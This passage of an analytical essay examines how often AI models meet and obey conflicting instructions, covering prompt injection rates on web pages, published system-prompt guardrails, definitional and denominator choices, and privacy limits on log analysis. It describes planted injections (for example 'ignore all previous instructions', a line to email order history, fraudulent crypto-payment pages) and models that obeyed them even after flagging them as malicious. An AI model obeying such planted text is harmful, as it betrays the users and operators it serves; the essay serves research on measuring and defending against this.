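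Even when an agent opens an affected page, the instruction may not reach the model. About 70% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' full collection were in places that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments in the page's code, and data meant for search engines. Many systems strip these and pass only the page's text to the model. If this removed the instructions from 70% of the affected pages, the random reader would encounter an instruction in about one session in 8,300.

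Other systems pass more of what they fetch to the model. In tests by Andrews, Claude models running in Claude Code came across instructions in headers during everyday tasks such as checking whether a website was up. The exposure rate therefore depends on both the web and the fetching software, which differs from product to product.

A site owner can observe some encounters directly. For *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), pages on monperrus.net included hidden instructions for any agent that read them to contact a particular address and give its name. In 11 days the log recorded 59 requests, 11 of which were tests. This is evidence that agents read planted instructions and act on them. But an agent that read the instructions and ignored them would make no request, so the owner can't calculate a rate without also knowing how many agents visited.

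### How often models follow what they find

Khodayari and colleagues tested what happens when a planted instruction does reach a model. They took 100 distinct injections from their collection, each with a page on which it had appeared. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats, asked for a summary each time, and checked all 5,200 replies by hand.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
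|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full code plus the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the signs that text was hidden. White text on a white background looks suspicious in the page's code, but reads like any other sentence once the code is gone. The figures for the longer formats were low partly because some pages were too long for the smaller models to process.

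Small models did worst, following 8% of the instructions in plain text. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and one from ByteDance, followed 5 in 800 across all formats and pointed out the injection in a quarter of runs. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

Multiplying these rates gives a first estimate from public data alone. If one session in 2,500 meets a planted instruction, and a model given the page's full code follows 1.1% of them, then the model follows a planted instruction in about one session in 225,000. This estimate is shaky even if the browsing assumption is right. The test gave each of the 100 injections equal weight, but 54 templates make up 95% of the full collection, so an agent would meet the common ones far more often than the test did. Stripping a page to plain text also removes its headers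 and comments, so any of the 100 injections placed there would never have reached the model. If there were any, the 3.9% rate understates how often the model follows the instructions that do reach it.

A rate measured with "print random numbers" is also a poor guide to how often competent attacks succeed. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of its Claude for Chrome browser agent, which Andrews cites, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. Mascellino reports that when Zscaler tried the cryptocurrency pages on 26 models, four made the fraudulent payment. Models have improved since 2025, but better attackers could raise the failure rate even if the number of pages counted stayed the same.

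A deeper limit is that a crawl doesn't include the user's request, which can determine whether an instruction on a page creates a conflict. In another of Andrews's tests, the Claude models didn't act on instructions in headers by default, but they complied in seven of nine runs when the user had asked them to do whatever the site directed. Some of that compliance may have been correct, since OpenAI's Model Spec lets a user give tool outputs authority in this way. The same header therefore conflicted with the user's wishes in one situation but arguably not in the other. The missing request matters little for "ignore all previous instructions", which clashes with almost any task, and 99% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed try to override the task like this. For milder instructions, counting pages gives only the number of possible conflicts.

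### Published system prompts

Published system prompts are the nearest public evidence of conflicts between operators and users, such as when a customer wants a refund from a shop that forbids refunds. Web pages provide no evidence of these conflicts.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from two places where people share custom assistants, OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. They counted the guardrails in each prompt, which they defined as instructions specific enough for a judge to say whether a reply obeyed them. "Respond only in English" counts, but "be humorous" is too vague. The prompts in their experiments averaged 5.1 guardrails, and those from the GPT Store had more.

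This is useful evidence that operators set many specific rules, each of which might conflict with what a user asks for. In one of the researchers' tests, models followed a few simple rules reasonably well, but their success rate fell towards zero as the number of rules rose to 20, even though none of the rules conflicted with each other.

The average is probably too high for assistants in general. Mu and colleagues wanted material for training and testing models, so they discarded prompts with no identifiable guardrails, which would exclude a prompt that only set up a character to play. They also removed prompts in languages other than English and very long prompts, though removing the long ones may have lowered the average. The GPT Store prompts came from public collections of text that people had extracted from the assistants, so assistants whose prompts stayed secret are missing. Custom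 assistants built by hobbyists may also differ a good deal from a bank's customer service system.

Even an exact average number of guardrails per prompt wouldn't give a conflict rate. Suppose a prompt has five guardrails, and each has the same independent chance q of conflicting with a given user's request. The chance of at least one conflict is 1 − (1 − q)⁵. If q is one in 1,000, about 0.5% of requests conflict with the prompt. If q is one in ten, about 41% do. Researchers can't estimate q from the prompts alone because the prompts don't include users' requests.

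Mu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the user messages. For each of 1,850 prompts, it wrote roughly five messages that conflicted with the guardrails and five that didn't. This split is as artificial as the mix of tasks in OpenAI's IH-Challenge.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt sets up an assistant called Carlos the Duck, who lives in Baltimore's harbour and may answer only in quacks and descriptions of what he does. One of the messages labelled as conflicting with it is a question about how geopolitics affects city ducks. There is a conflict if the user wants an actual opinion, but if the user is playing along, an answer in quacks and descriptions would follow the prompt and give the user what they want.

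Published prompts contain both sides of one kind of conflict, where a prompt contradicts itself. For example, a shop's prompt might contain an instruction to keep every answer under 50 words and another to always quote the full returns policy. A reader can spot this problem without seeing any customer's messages. Researchers could count such contradictions across all the public prompts, or compare the prompts with the rules that providers publish. But this would give the share of prompts that contain a conflict, which may differ from how often conflicts occur in use. An assistant with three users would count as much as one with three million, and the contradiction in the shop's prompt would cause trouble only when a customer asked about returns.

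## The case that there is no single rate to measure

A sceptic would say that there is no single rate of instruction conflicts to find, though researchers assume one when they count conflicts in logs or estimate them from web pages. Even with every conversation in the world, no privacy limits and a perfect detector, a researcher would still have to decide which clashes count as conflicts and what to divide them by. Different reasonable choices can give rates that differ by a factor of a hundred for the same conversations. On this view, researchers should publish only conditional rates and say openly that there is no overall rate behind them.

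### What counts as a conflict

Most of the trouble with defining a conflict comes from the requirement that both instructions apply.

Under the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model first collects candidate instructions from the Spec itself and from the plain text of system, developer and user messages. It then filters out any candidate that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake, such as a sentence with a missing "not". Someone who counted conflicts among the remaining, applicable instructions would find almost none, because the filter has removed them, but counting before the filter would include every change of mind and every typo. A useful definition lies somewhere in between, and people can draw the line in different places.

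A user might ask for a summary in French and two messages later ask for it in English. The two requests are incompatible, but the user has withdrawn the first, so hardly anyone would want to count this in a conflict rate.

Standing requests are harder to classify. The October 2026 edition of the Model Spec gives the example of a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask one question and order it if the user confirms, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should ask nothing. thezvi describes a third version, in which the user says to order the cake despite the earlier rule, and the model should simply order it. A classifier that compared the words would probably flag all three orders, though only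 the plain request for cake leaves any doubt about what the user wants. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, and if OpenAI came to agree, the request to order the cake despite the earlier rule would also become a conflict.

The rate depends on whether a rule that never comes up in a conversation can count as a conflict. The shoe shop's ban on refunds is in the system prompt of every conversation, including those with customers who only want to know their size. If a conflict exists whenever the prompt contains a rule that some customer might want broken, the rate is close to 100%. If a conflict exists only when the customer asks for a refund, the rate is much lower. Some customers write only "my boots split, what can I do?", which may or may not be a request for a refund.

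Clashes of style raise a different problem. The shop's prompt asks for short answers, and a customer asks for a full explanation of how to waterproof leather. A good answer of 120 words might satisfy both. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) call two instructions a hard conflict if following both is impossible, and a soft conflict if it is difficult but possible. Their example of a soft conflict is an instruction to write at least 300 words together with one never to repeat a word. Whether that is difficult depends on the writer, so if researchers counted soft conflicts, the rate would fall whenever models improved, even if the instructions stayed the same.

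Some web pages contain harmless requests to AI readers, such as the warranty page's request to end the summary with its slogan. If only instructions from a source with authority can conflict, this request doesn't count, because the page has no authority. But that definition also excludes the planted line about emailing the order history, along with nearly every other prompt injection. Security researchers therefore need a definition based on what would happen if the model obeyed, regardless of the source's authority. Under that definition, the slogan request might count, depending on how much the user minds the advertisement.

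Two rules can also conflict within one system prompt, and the instruction hierarchy often doesn't settle which takes priority. OpenAI's rule about later instructions applies to later messages, but these two rules are in the same message. Under the Model Spec, the model should go by the overall purpose of the scenario, which is sensible but leaves room for disagreement. An observer could count such a conflict without being able to tell whether the model handled it wrongly. The conditional failure rate for these conflicts has no clear meaning until somebody decides what the right answer was.

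### Reading for intent

The October 2026 edition makes the definition depend more on judgement. It requires models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend, not only follow instructions literally, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's idea of what people want.

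OpenAI hasn't said what this means for counting conflicts, but a count based on the new edition would presumably include fewer textual clashes. In one example described by Clubic, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 plane ticket change fee waived "by any means". The airline's customer service says that only bereaved travellers get an exception. ChatGPT has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay, rather than invent a death in the family. Read literally, "by any means" contradicts OpenAI's rules on honesty. But most people who say it to an assistant don't mean fraud, so counting by intent would probably exclude this example.

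The new edition could also lower a count more simply, by removing defaults that users' preferences conflicted with. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and Newsroom America reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. A formatting preference that conflicted with one of OpenAI's defaults in September no longer does. So a count of textual conflicts between provider and user could have dropped on 29 October 2026 even if users' behavior hadn't changed.

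Reading for intent also adds some conflicts. In an example from the 2025 edition, the operator's prompt sets up the assistant to give culinary advice for a recipe app, and the user asks for the latest sports news. Nothing in the prompt forbids sports, but OpenAI wants the assistant to steer the user back to cooking because the request violates the spirit of the prompt. A program that looked for incompatible wording would miss this conflict, and similar requests may be common. It is therefore uncertain whether reading for intent raises or lowers the total, even if it reduces the number of textual clashes.

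The new edition also doesn't settle the borderline cases. thezvi complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the reader how to handle difficult ones. Two people could consult the document while labeling the same conversations and still report different rates. Other providers also have their own rules, so the same exchange might count as a conflict under one company's rules but not another's.

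### 170 pairs of rules

The most careful study of conflicts within system prompts, *Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026), shows how much depends on these choices. It examined six public prompts, four of them for agents (Manus, Lovable, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent) and the other two for ChatGPT with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini Diffusion. It excluded prompts available only as leaks.

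The WIRE method first extracts the rules from each prompt, 276 across all the prompts. One coding prompt, for example, has a rule to refactor (tidy up) inefficient code and another not to modify the code if the requested feature already exists. WIRE then translates each rule into one or more clauses, 560 in total, in a restricted, Python-like notation. Each clause records when the rule applies, what behaviour it concerns, and whether it requires or forbids that behaviour.

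Next, WIRE compares all 30,944 pairs of clauses that appear in the same prompt. It skips pairs that concern different choices, and uses a logic solver to check whether the rest could apply at the same moment and make incompatible demands. It flags the two coding rules, because a user might ask for an existing feature in a file that also needs refactoring. In total, WIRE found 170 candidate pairs, or 0.55% of those it compared.

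The solver's result is only a logical possibility, so WIRE looks for a realistic request that would trigger both rules. It tries messages from public collections first. If none fits, it adds a sentence or two to a real message, and if that fails, a model writes a request from scratch. This produced 1,402 test situations. Yan and colleagues ran them on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and MiniMax-M2, normally with five attempts each. The ChatGPT and Gemini Diffusion prompts each ran on only one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply obeyed the two rules. The model broke at least one rule in 64.6% of the 13,335 trials where both rules still applied after the reply and the judge could tell whether the model had followed them.

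| Prompt | Rules | Candidate pairs | Test situations | Judged trials | Broke at least one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 69 | 33 | 259 | 2,616 | 74.4% |
| OpenHands | 47 | 39 | 341 | 4,659 | 47.7% |
| Lovable | 36 | 60 | 463 | 4,719 | 76.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 12 | 4 | 27 | 83 | 62.7% |
| Gemini Diffusion | 31 | 12 | 111 | 526 | 54.2% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 81 | 22 | 201 | 732 | 67.2% |
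| All six | 276 | 170 | 1,402 | 13,335 | 64.6% |

Yan and colleagues warn repeatedly that their results are not deployment frequencies. It would be wrong to quote 0.55% as the share of instructions that conflict, or 64.6% as how often agents fail because of conflicts.

The 0.55% figure describes the text of six prompts, and it depends on the choice of denominator. It is the 170 candidate pairs of rules divided by the number of clause comparisons. The same 170 pairs are 2.2% of the 7,828 possible pairs of rules in the six prompts. Every prompt has at least four candidate pairs, so 100% of the prompts contain at least one. These percentages include no data from users, so they can't show how often a conflict comes up.

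The 64.6% comes from situations that WIRE deliberately searched for. One of the requests written from scratch, for Lovable, asks the agent to fix three independent bugs at once and to use the debugging tools before looking at any code, which few customers would ask for. Lovable could estimate a frequency by taking a random sample of its real requests and counting those where both rules in at least one of the 60 pairs apply. The model calls for the whole study cost about $374, so expense need not be an obstacle.

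It is also unclear how many of the 13,335 trials contained a conflict in the strict sense. The model followed both rules in 35.4% of them, so if the judge was right, the rules in those trials were compatible. Yan and colleagues suggest that some prompts contain implied exceptions and that WIRE's notation is sometimes too crude to capture them. A human rater agreed with 84.2% of the judge's labels, so the judge was not always right.

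Some test situations also stopped being conflicts while the model worked. An agent might read the file and discover that the feature doesn't exist yet, so the rule against changing the code no longer applies. Whether an agent faces a conflict can therefore depend on what it has found out so far, and a researcher has to decide when to check.

### What the missing controls would add

Models often break rules even when the rules don't conflict. When Elder and colleagues gave models two compatible instructions, the models followed between 56% and 88% of them. A model that follows each of two compatible rules 60% of the time, independently, will follow both 36% of the time, which is almost exactly what Yan and colleagues observed. Conflict very likely played some part in their results, but the data can't rule out that it played none.

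In 22.5% of the trials, the model broke both rules. When two rules contradict each other, a model has to break one but can still follow the other, so presumably at least some of these were ordinary failures to follow instructions.

The most useful control would be to delete one of the two rules and run the same situations again. If a model broke the refactoring rule in 50% of trials with both rules in the prompt and 45% with only that rule, the conflict would account for only five percentage points. A second control would replace the deleted rule with a compatible one about the same behaviour, to test whether the extra violations came from the contradiction or just from having more instructions to follow.

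Swapping the order of the rules would also show whether the models responded to the rules' positions or to their content, which the current results leave unclear. With ChatGPT's prompt, the model obeyed only the later rule in 41.7% of trials and only the earlier one in 9.3%. With Gemini Diffusion's prompt, those figures were 5.3% and 45.8%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran none of these controls. Running all of them would give a better conditional failure rate but would not measure how often conflicts occur in use.

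WhoWins, the benchmark that Laddha and colleagues built, has some of these controls. Each scenario's options are mutually exclusive, such as writing the same field name in camelCase or in snake_case. Laddha and colleagues also asked for each option by itself as a control, and sent the same instructions in different orders and layouts. Code scored all 1,887,356 replies, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

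Even the conditional rate varied with where the instructions appeared, which supports the sceptic's view that there is no single rate to measure. Among replies that followed either of two conflicting instructions, Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off followed the first in 87% of cases when both were in the same message, but in only 34% when they were in separate messages. Across all the models, the figure ranged from 72% to 95% within one message and from 23% to 63% across two.

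The model matters as much as the layout. When an operator's instruction came first and a later one conflicted with it, Qwen3-8B followed the operator's in 7% of cases and Qwen3.5-27B in 42%, both with thinking off. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the operator when they acted. We therefore can't say how often models ignore the operator without specifying the model and the layout. A provider that counted conflicts in its logs would also need to record the layout of each one, so that the count could be multiplied by the right failure rate.

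### Chats, sessions and steps

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, they would still have to choose a denominator, and that choice can greatly change the rate. Suppose a provider serves 1,000 chats of four turns each and 100 agent sessions of 200 tool calls each, and that 10 of the chats and 20 of the agent sessions contain a conflict.

| What the provider counts | Conflicts | Divided by | Rate |
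|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Agent sessions | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Chats and agent sessions together | 30 | 1,100 | 2.7% |
| Turns and tool calls | 30 | 24,000 | 0.125% |
| Turns and tool calls, with each agent conflict counted at every step where it stands | 1,010 | 24,000 | 4.2% |

A conflict in an agent's work often lasts for many steps. If a project file says never to edit the tests and the user has asked for a change that requires editing them, both instructions apply until someone withdraws one. The last row of the table therefore assumes that each of the 20 agent conflicts lasts 50 steps, which makes 1,000 conflicted steps, plus 10 from the chats.

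All five rates are correct, but they can rank the products differently. Per session, agents have 20 times as many conflicts as chats. Per step, with each conflict counted once, agents have one conflict in every 1,000 tool calls and chats have one in every 400 turns, so chats look worse. A company that wanted to reassure people about its agents could truthfully cite the per-step comparison.

Published work has the same problem. Khodayari and colleagues' rates for planted instructions depend on whether one counts pages or hosts, and Anthropic's count of tool calls gives long tasks extra weight.

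A subtler case is the conflict score that Elder and colleagues use to explain why models do worse with longer lists of instructions. For every pair of instructions in a prompt, they have a model write several replies and count those that break at least one of the two. They add up the counts and divide by the number of instructions:

conflict score = (sum of the counts over all ordered pairs) ÷ (number of instructions)

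The average score rises from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten because longer lists contain more pairs. A list of k instructions has k × (k − 1) ordered pairs, and the score divides by k, which leaves a factor of k − 1. Dividing by the number of pairs instead gives 0.24 for two instructions, 0.22 for four and 0.23 for six, eight and ten, so a typical pair is no harder to satisfy in a long list than in a short one. Whether conflict increases with length therefore depends on whether one measures it per prompt or per pair, and both measures are reasonable.

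### When the mix of uses changes

A pooled rate can change even when the rate for each kind of session stays the same. Suppose the provider's agent business doubles to 200 sessions, of which 40 contain a conflict, while the chats stay as they were. The pooled rate rises by about half, from 2.7% to 50 in 1,200, or 4.2% (the match with the last row of the table is a coincidence). The rate is still 1% for chats and 20% for agent sessions, so users would notice no difference.

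The direction of the change also depends on the unit. If the rate is measured per turn or tool call and each conflict is counted once, the pooled rate falls from 0.125% to 0.114%, because the new sessions add many steps without a new conflict.

The pooled rate can hide real progress in the same way. If the provider cut the conflict rate by a tenth in both products while the number of agent sessions doubled, there would be 9 conflicted chats and 36 conflicted sessions. The pooled rate would be 3.75%, well above its starting value.

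A change in users and tasks may already have affected another statistic, the length of the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code. These stretches had been growing but became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. It suspects that a larger and more varied group of users is part of the reason, along with people returning from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work, but it can't separate these causes. A conflict rate for the same weeks would have been just as hard to interpret.

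### What a fixed set of rates can do

One reply to the sceptic is that these objections apply to a carelessly defined statistic, not to measurement in general. Governments publish several unemployment rates, which differ in whom they count as looking for work. None is the true rate, but each has a fixed definition, so economists can compare it across decades. A provider could similarly track, for example, the share of coding sessions in which a user's request can't be carried out without breaking a rule in a project file.

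The standard remedy for a changing mix is to hold the mix fixed. In the example, the provider would keep weighting its results as if there were 1,000 chats for every 100 agent sessions. After the agent business doubled, the adjusted rate would still be 2.7%. If the rate in each product fell by a tenth, the adjusted rate would fall to 2.5%, as it should. The choice of weights is arbitrary, and after a few years of growth in agents the old weights would no longer match actual use. Statistical offices have the same problem with price indexes, and they deal with it by updating the basket of goods.

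The total number of failures doesn't require a single rate either. One can calculate the failures for each kind of use and add them up:

failures = sum over kinds of use of (uses × conflict rate × conditional failure rate)

Suppose models mishandle 10% of conflicts in chats and 30% in agent sessions. The original traffic then produces 1 failure in chats and 6 in agent sessions, for a total of 7. If the number of agent sessions doubles, the total rises to 13. The pooled figures alone (a conflict in 2.7% of uses and a failure in 23% of conflicts) would give a prediction between 7 and 8. So the sceptic's conditional rates give a better answer than a single rate would, even to a question about all use worldwide.

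This reply seems right, but it works only if the definition stays the same, and OpenAI has just revised the document that a definition might rest on. A provider could address this by labelling a few months of conversations under both the old and new definitions, so that readers could see how much of any change in the measured rate came from the wording.

One drawback of conditional rates is that there can be too many of them. With four sources of instructions there are ten kinds of conflict, six between two different sources and four within a single source. Measuring each kind under three definitions and in four units would produce 120 rates for every product. Many would be based on only a handful of cases, and a provider could publish just the ones it liked. A short list that the provider announced before counting would be far more useful than a long one compiled afterwards.

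The right unit depends on what somebody wants to know:

| Question | Suitable unit |
|---|---|
| How likely is the task I give this agent to run into a conflict? | Sessions of that product |
| How many checks would a safeguard run for each conflict it meets? | Requests to the model, counting a standing conflict every time |
| How many people encounter a conflict? | Users over a stated period, such as a week |
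| Does this operator's prompt need rewriting? | Conversations that use the prompt |
| Are agents meeting more planted instructions? | Pages that agents open |

Whatever the unit, the conflict rate and the failure rate have to share it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of giving way at each step where a conflict stands. Over 50 steps, if the chances are independent, the probability that it gives way at least once is

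1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

One would expect about eight of the 20 conflicted sessions to include a failure. Multiplying the 20 sessions by the 1% per-step rate gives 0.2, which is too low by a factor of about 40. Multiplying a count of tasks by the per-attempt rate in Guo and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini would be the same mistake.

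## What privacy limits remove from log analysis

Once a provider has chosen a definition and a unit, it can try to count conflicts in its own logs. But those logs contain medical histories, legal disputes and unreleased source code, so the provider needs a way to count without its staff reading people's conversations. Existing methods for this work well for broad questions about what people use AI for, but conflicts are harder to count this way.

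### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes the method that Anthropic's usage studies use. Claude models read the conversations, and people see only the results.

A small model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups similar answers into clusters. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description. An analyst might learn what share of conversations concerned crossword clues without seeing any of those conversations.

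Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The first model has to leave names and other identifying details out of its answers. The software then drops any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts. The model that describes the clusters also has to leave out private information. A final model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

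To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about subjects such as making illegal drugs, perhaps partly because Claude had been evasive when writing those chats.

They estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Agent sessions are far longer, but at the same 2024 prices, having the small model read 100,000 sessions of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500, a small expense for a large provider.

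The 94% figure is little evidence of how well Clio would find conflicts, because it's much easier to recognise that a conversation is about shoes than to notice that a customer's request breaks a rule in the system prompt. When staff compared 200 real conversations with their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests. That does little harm in a study of topics, but if a summary omits either of two conflicting instructions, someone reading it can't see the conflict. Even an accurate summary, such as "The user asked for a refund for damaged boots", can leave out the shop's ban on refunds.

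A provider would therefore have to ask the model about conflicts directly, while it can still read the whole conversation. Anthropic did something similar with Clio in 2024, using a yes-or-no question to pick out conversations about US politics before the election.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Researchers can now write their own multiple-choice questions, and the software tallies the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends this kind of classification for measuring how common something is, because clustering the same data twice gives different clusters. It also warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation, however small, if the question requires one. A question about conflicts would therefore need a "no conflict" option.

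### The customers who are missing

The results in the 2024 paper came only from people using the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Tamkin and colleagues left out the Team and Enterprise plans, which businesses buy, and all API traffic, so the results cover almost no conflicts like the shoe shop's.

Anthropic has relaxed this exclusion for some studies, such as the one of a million tool calls, but kept it for its 2026 pilot with outside researchers.

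Leaving out businesses could change the measured rate a lot. Suppose half of the traffic is consumer conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 contains a conflict, and half is business conversations, of which 1 in 100 does. The overall rate is 0.55%, but a study of only the consumer conversations would report 0.1%.

Some business customers also have agreements that stop the provider from keeping their text. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't retain their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports one exception, for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Ordinary ChatGPT users have never had this option, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero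 data retention*.

Anthropic moved the other way in June 2026, when it began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models and the exceptions, and Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* covers personal accounts. The terms differ enough that the same company could have five years of one person's chats and nothing from a bank:

| Customer | What the provider keeps |
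|---|---|
| OpenAI API customer with zero retention | No prompts or replies after processing, apart from the flagged images |
| Anthropic business customer using a Fable or Mythos model | Prompts and replies for at least 30 days, by default |
| Eligible Anthropic customer using Fable for its own internal applications | Nothing, under a temporary arrangement |
| Eligible Anthropic customer using other models | Nothing, if its agreement provides for zero retention |
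| Claude consumer who allows training | Chats for up to five years |
| Claude consumer who doesn't | Chats for 30 days |

Anthropic says that when a customer uses one of its most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, any retained data stays with Amazon or Google rather than Anthropic.

A provider could still count conflicts under zero retention, because it has to process the text. A classifier could label each request as it came in, add one to a running total if the request contained a conflict, and keep nothing else. OpenAI already runs automated safety checks on individual requests from zero-retention customers. But once the text is gone, nobody can check the label or apply a new definition to old traffic. If each request is counted separately, nobody can tell from the total whether 50 flagged requests were 50 conflicts or one conflict that lasted 50 steps.

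The providers may soon see even less. In November 2026, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI was testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its models process them. To count conflicts in those conversations, OpenAI would need to run the classifier inside the protected system and release only the total.

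### What size thresholds delete

Suppose a provider analyses a sample of a million API conversations from many operators. For 200 of the operators' products, the sample includes three conversations each in which a customer asks for something the system prompt forbids, making 600 conflicts in total. The rules have little in common: one forbids refunds at a shop, another forbids discussing sport in a recipe app, and another forbids recommending shares at a bank.

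If the tool sorts the conflicts by subject and drops every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, it will drop all 200 clusters, and the published results will contain no conflicts.

In practice some might remain, because Anthropic merges clusters that are too small to publish separately. The 600 could end up under a heading such as "customers who wanted something the assistant couldn't provide", along with many requests that didn't conflict with any instructions.

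A yes-or-no tally avoids the problem, since 600 answers of "yes" would easily exceed the minimum. But the total would not show how many conflicts of each type there were, which one needs to apply the right failure rates. Anthropic also suppresses small intersections between categories, so a table of conflicts by type and product would have gaps wherever a combination was rare.

Privacy limits might remove the cases people most want to know about. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. If a planted instruction made a company's agent send the customer database to a stranger, the event would count as one conversation and fall below any privacy threshold.

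Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results of the 2026 pilot. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic's main response is to require more users per cluster, and it expects to raise its minimums "substantially". This will protect privacy better but make rare conflicts harder to study.

Anthropic's safety staff have a different version of Clio, with no size thresholds and no final audit. Staff can trace its results to individual accounts, but only a small number are authorised to see them. In 2024 this version also covered some API traffic, except from trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. It helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, even though none of their conversations broke the rules on its own. Anthropic's *How does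 Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* still describes the research and safety versions as separate.

Staff using the safety version could in principle find all 600 conflicts and trace each to its operator, while the public would see none. There is no sign that Anthropic has used it this way. A safety investigation also might not give a good base rate, because it often starts from a selected group of conversations, such as those about an election.

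### Adding noise to a total

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions to leave out private details. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that these protections can fail. They ran a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with public ones, and recovered the patient's medical history from up to 65% of targeted chats by planting conversations in the data. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because an outsider wouldn't know which question a study was asking or when it was collecting conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving more researchers access makes those details easier to learn, and that only a formal privacy guarantee would be enough.

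Differential privacy is the best-known formal guarantee. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one person's data added or removed, and M the procedure that produces the result. M is differentially private at level ε if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

At ε = 1, including a person's data makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so someone who reads the result learns little about whether that person was in the data.

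Tamkin and colleagues thought this would be difficult to apply to Clio, because it produces detailed written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) presents a similar system that does have a formal guarantee. But a conflict rate is only a number, and protecting a number is easy. If each person counts at most once, one person can change the total by at most 1. The provider adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose standard deviation is

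√2 ÷ ε ≈ 1.4 when ε = 1.

With privacy noise added, a count of 600 might be published as 599 or 602. Drawing another random sample of the same size would typically change the count by about 24, so the noise would be hard to notice.

The noise can become a problem if the provider publishes many numbers or wants to protect more than individuals. If it published 120 separate counts and one person could affect all of them, the simplest way to keep ε at 1 overall would add noise of about 170 to each. If the provider wanted to protect operators and one operator could contribute up to 1,000 conflicts, the noise would be about 1,400, more than twice the count itself. The provider could instead count how many operators had at least one conflict, which would bring the noise back down to 1.4 but wouldn't measure how many conflicts occurred.

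For a short list of totals, then, checking whether the classifier counted the right things is a bigger obstacle than noise. Suppose that in 400 of the 600 supposed conflicts, the customer had merely changed their mind. Differential privacy would protect those customers, but the published figure would still be about three times the true number.

In Anthropic's pilot, the results depended on how researchers worded their questions, and errors were "hard to catch" because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by revising a question many times over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

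Anthropic once removed all the answers to a question from Oxford's results because it suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading descriptions. A reader can notice when a written description looks odd, but can't spot a wrong yes-or-no count in the same way, since 0.6% looks as plausible as 0.06%. The accuracy figures from 2024 don't help either, since Anthropic warns that they apply to topics and that the paper never tested questions requiring a judgement about the model's behaviour. Asking whether Claude had handled a conflict correctly would require such a judgement.

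The classifier that counts conflicts is a language model, so it could follow instructions planted in the conversations it reads, and the conversations of most interest may contain such instructions. For example, if a planted line tells every AI reader to report that nothing is wrong, the classifier could leave that conflict out of the count.

### What data protection law allows

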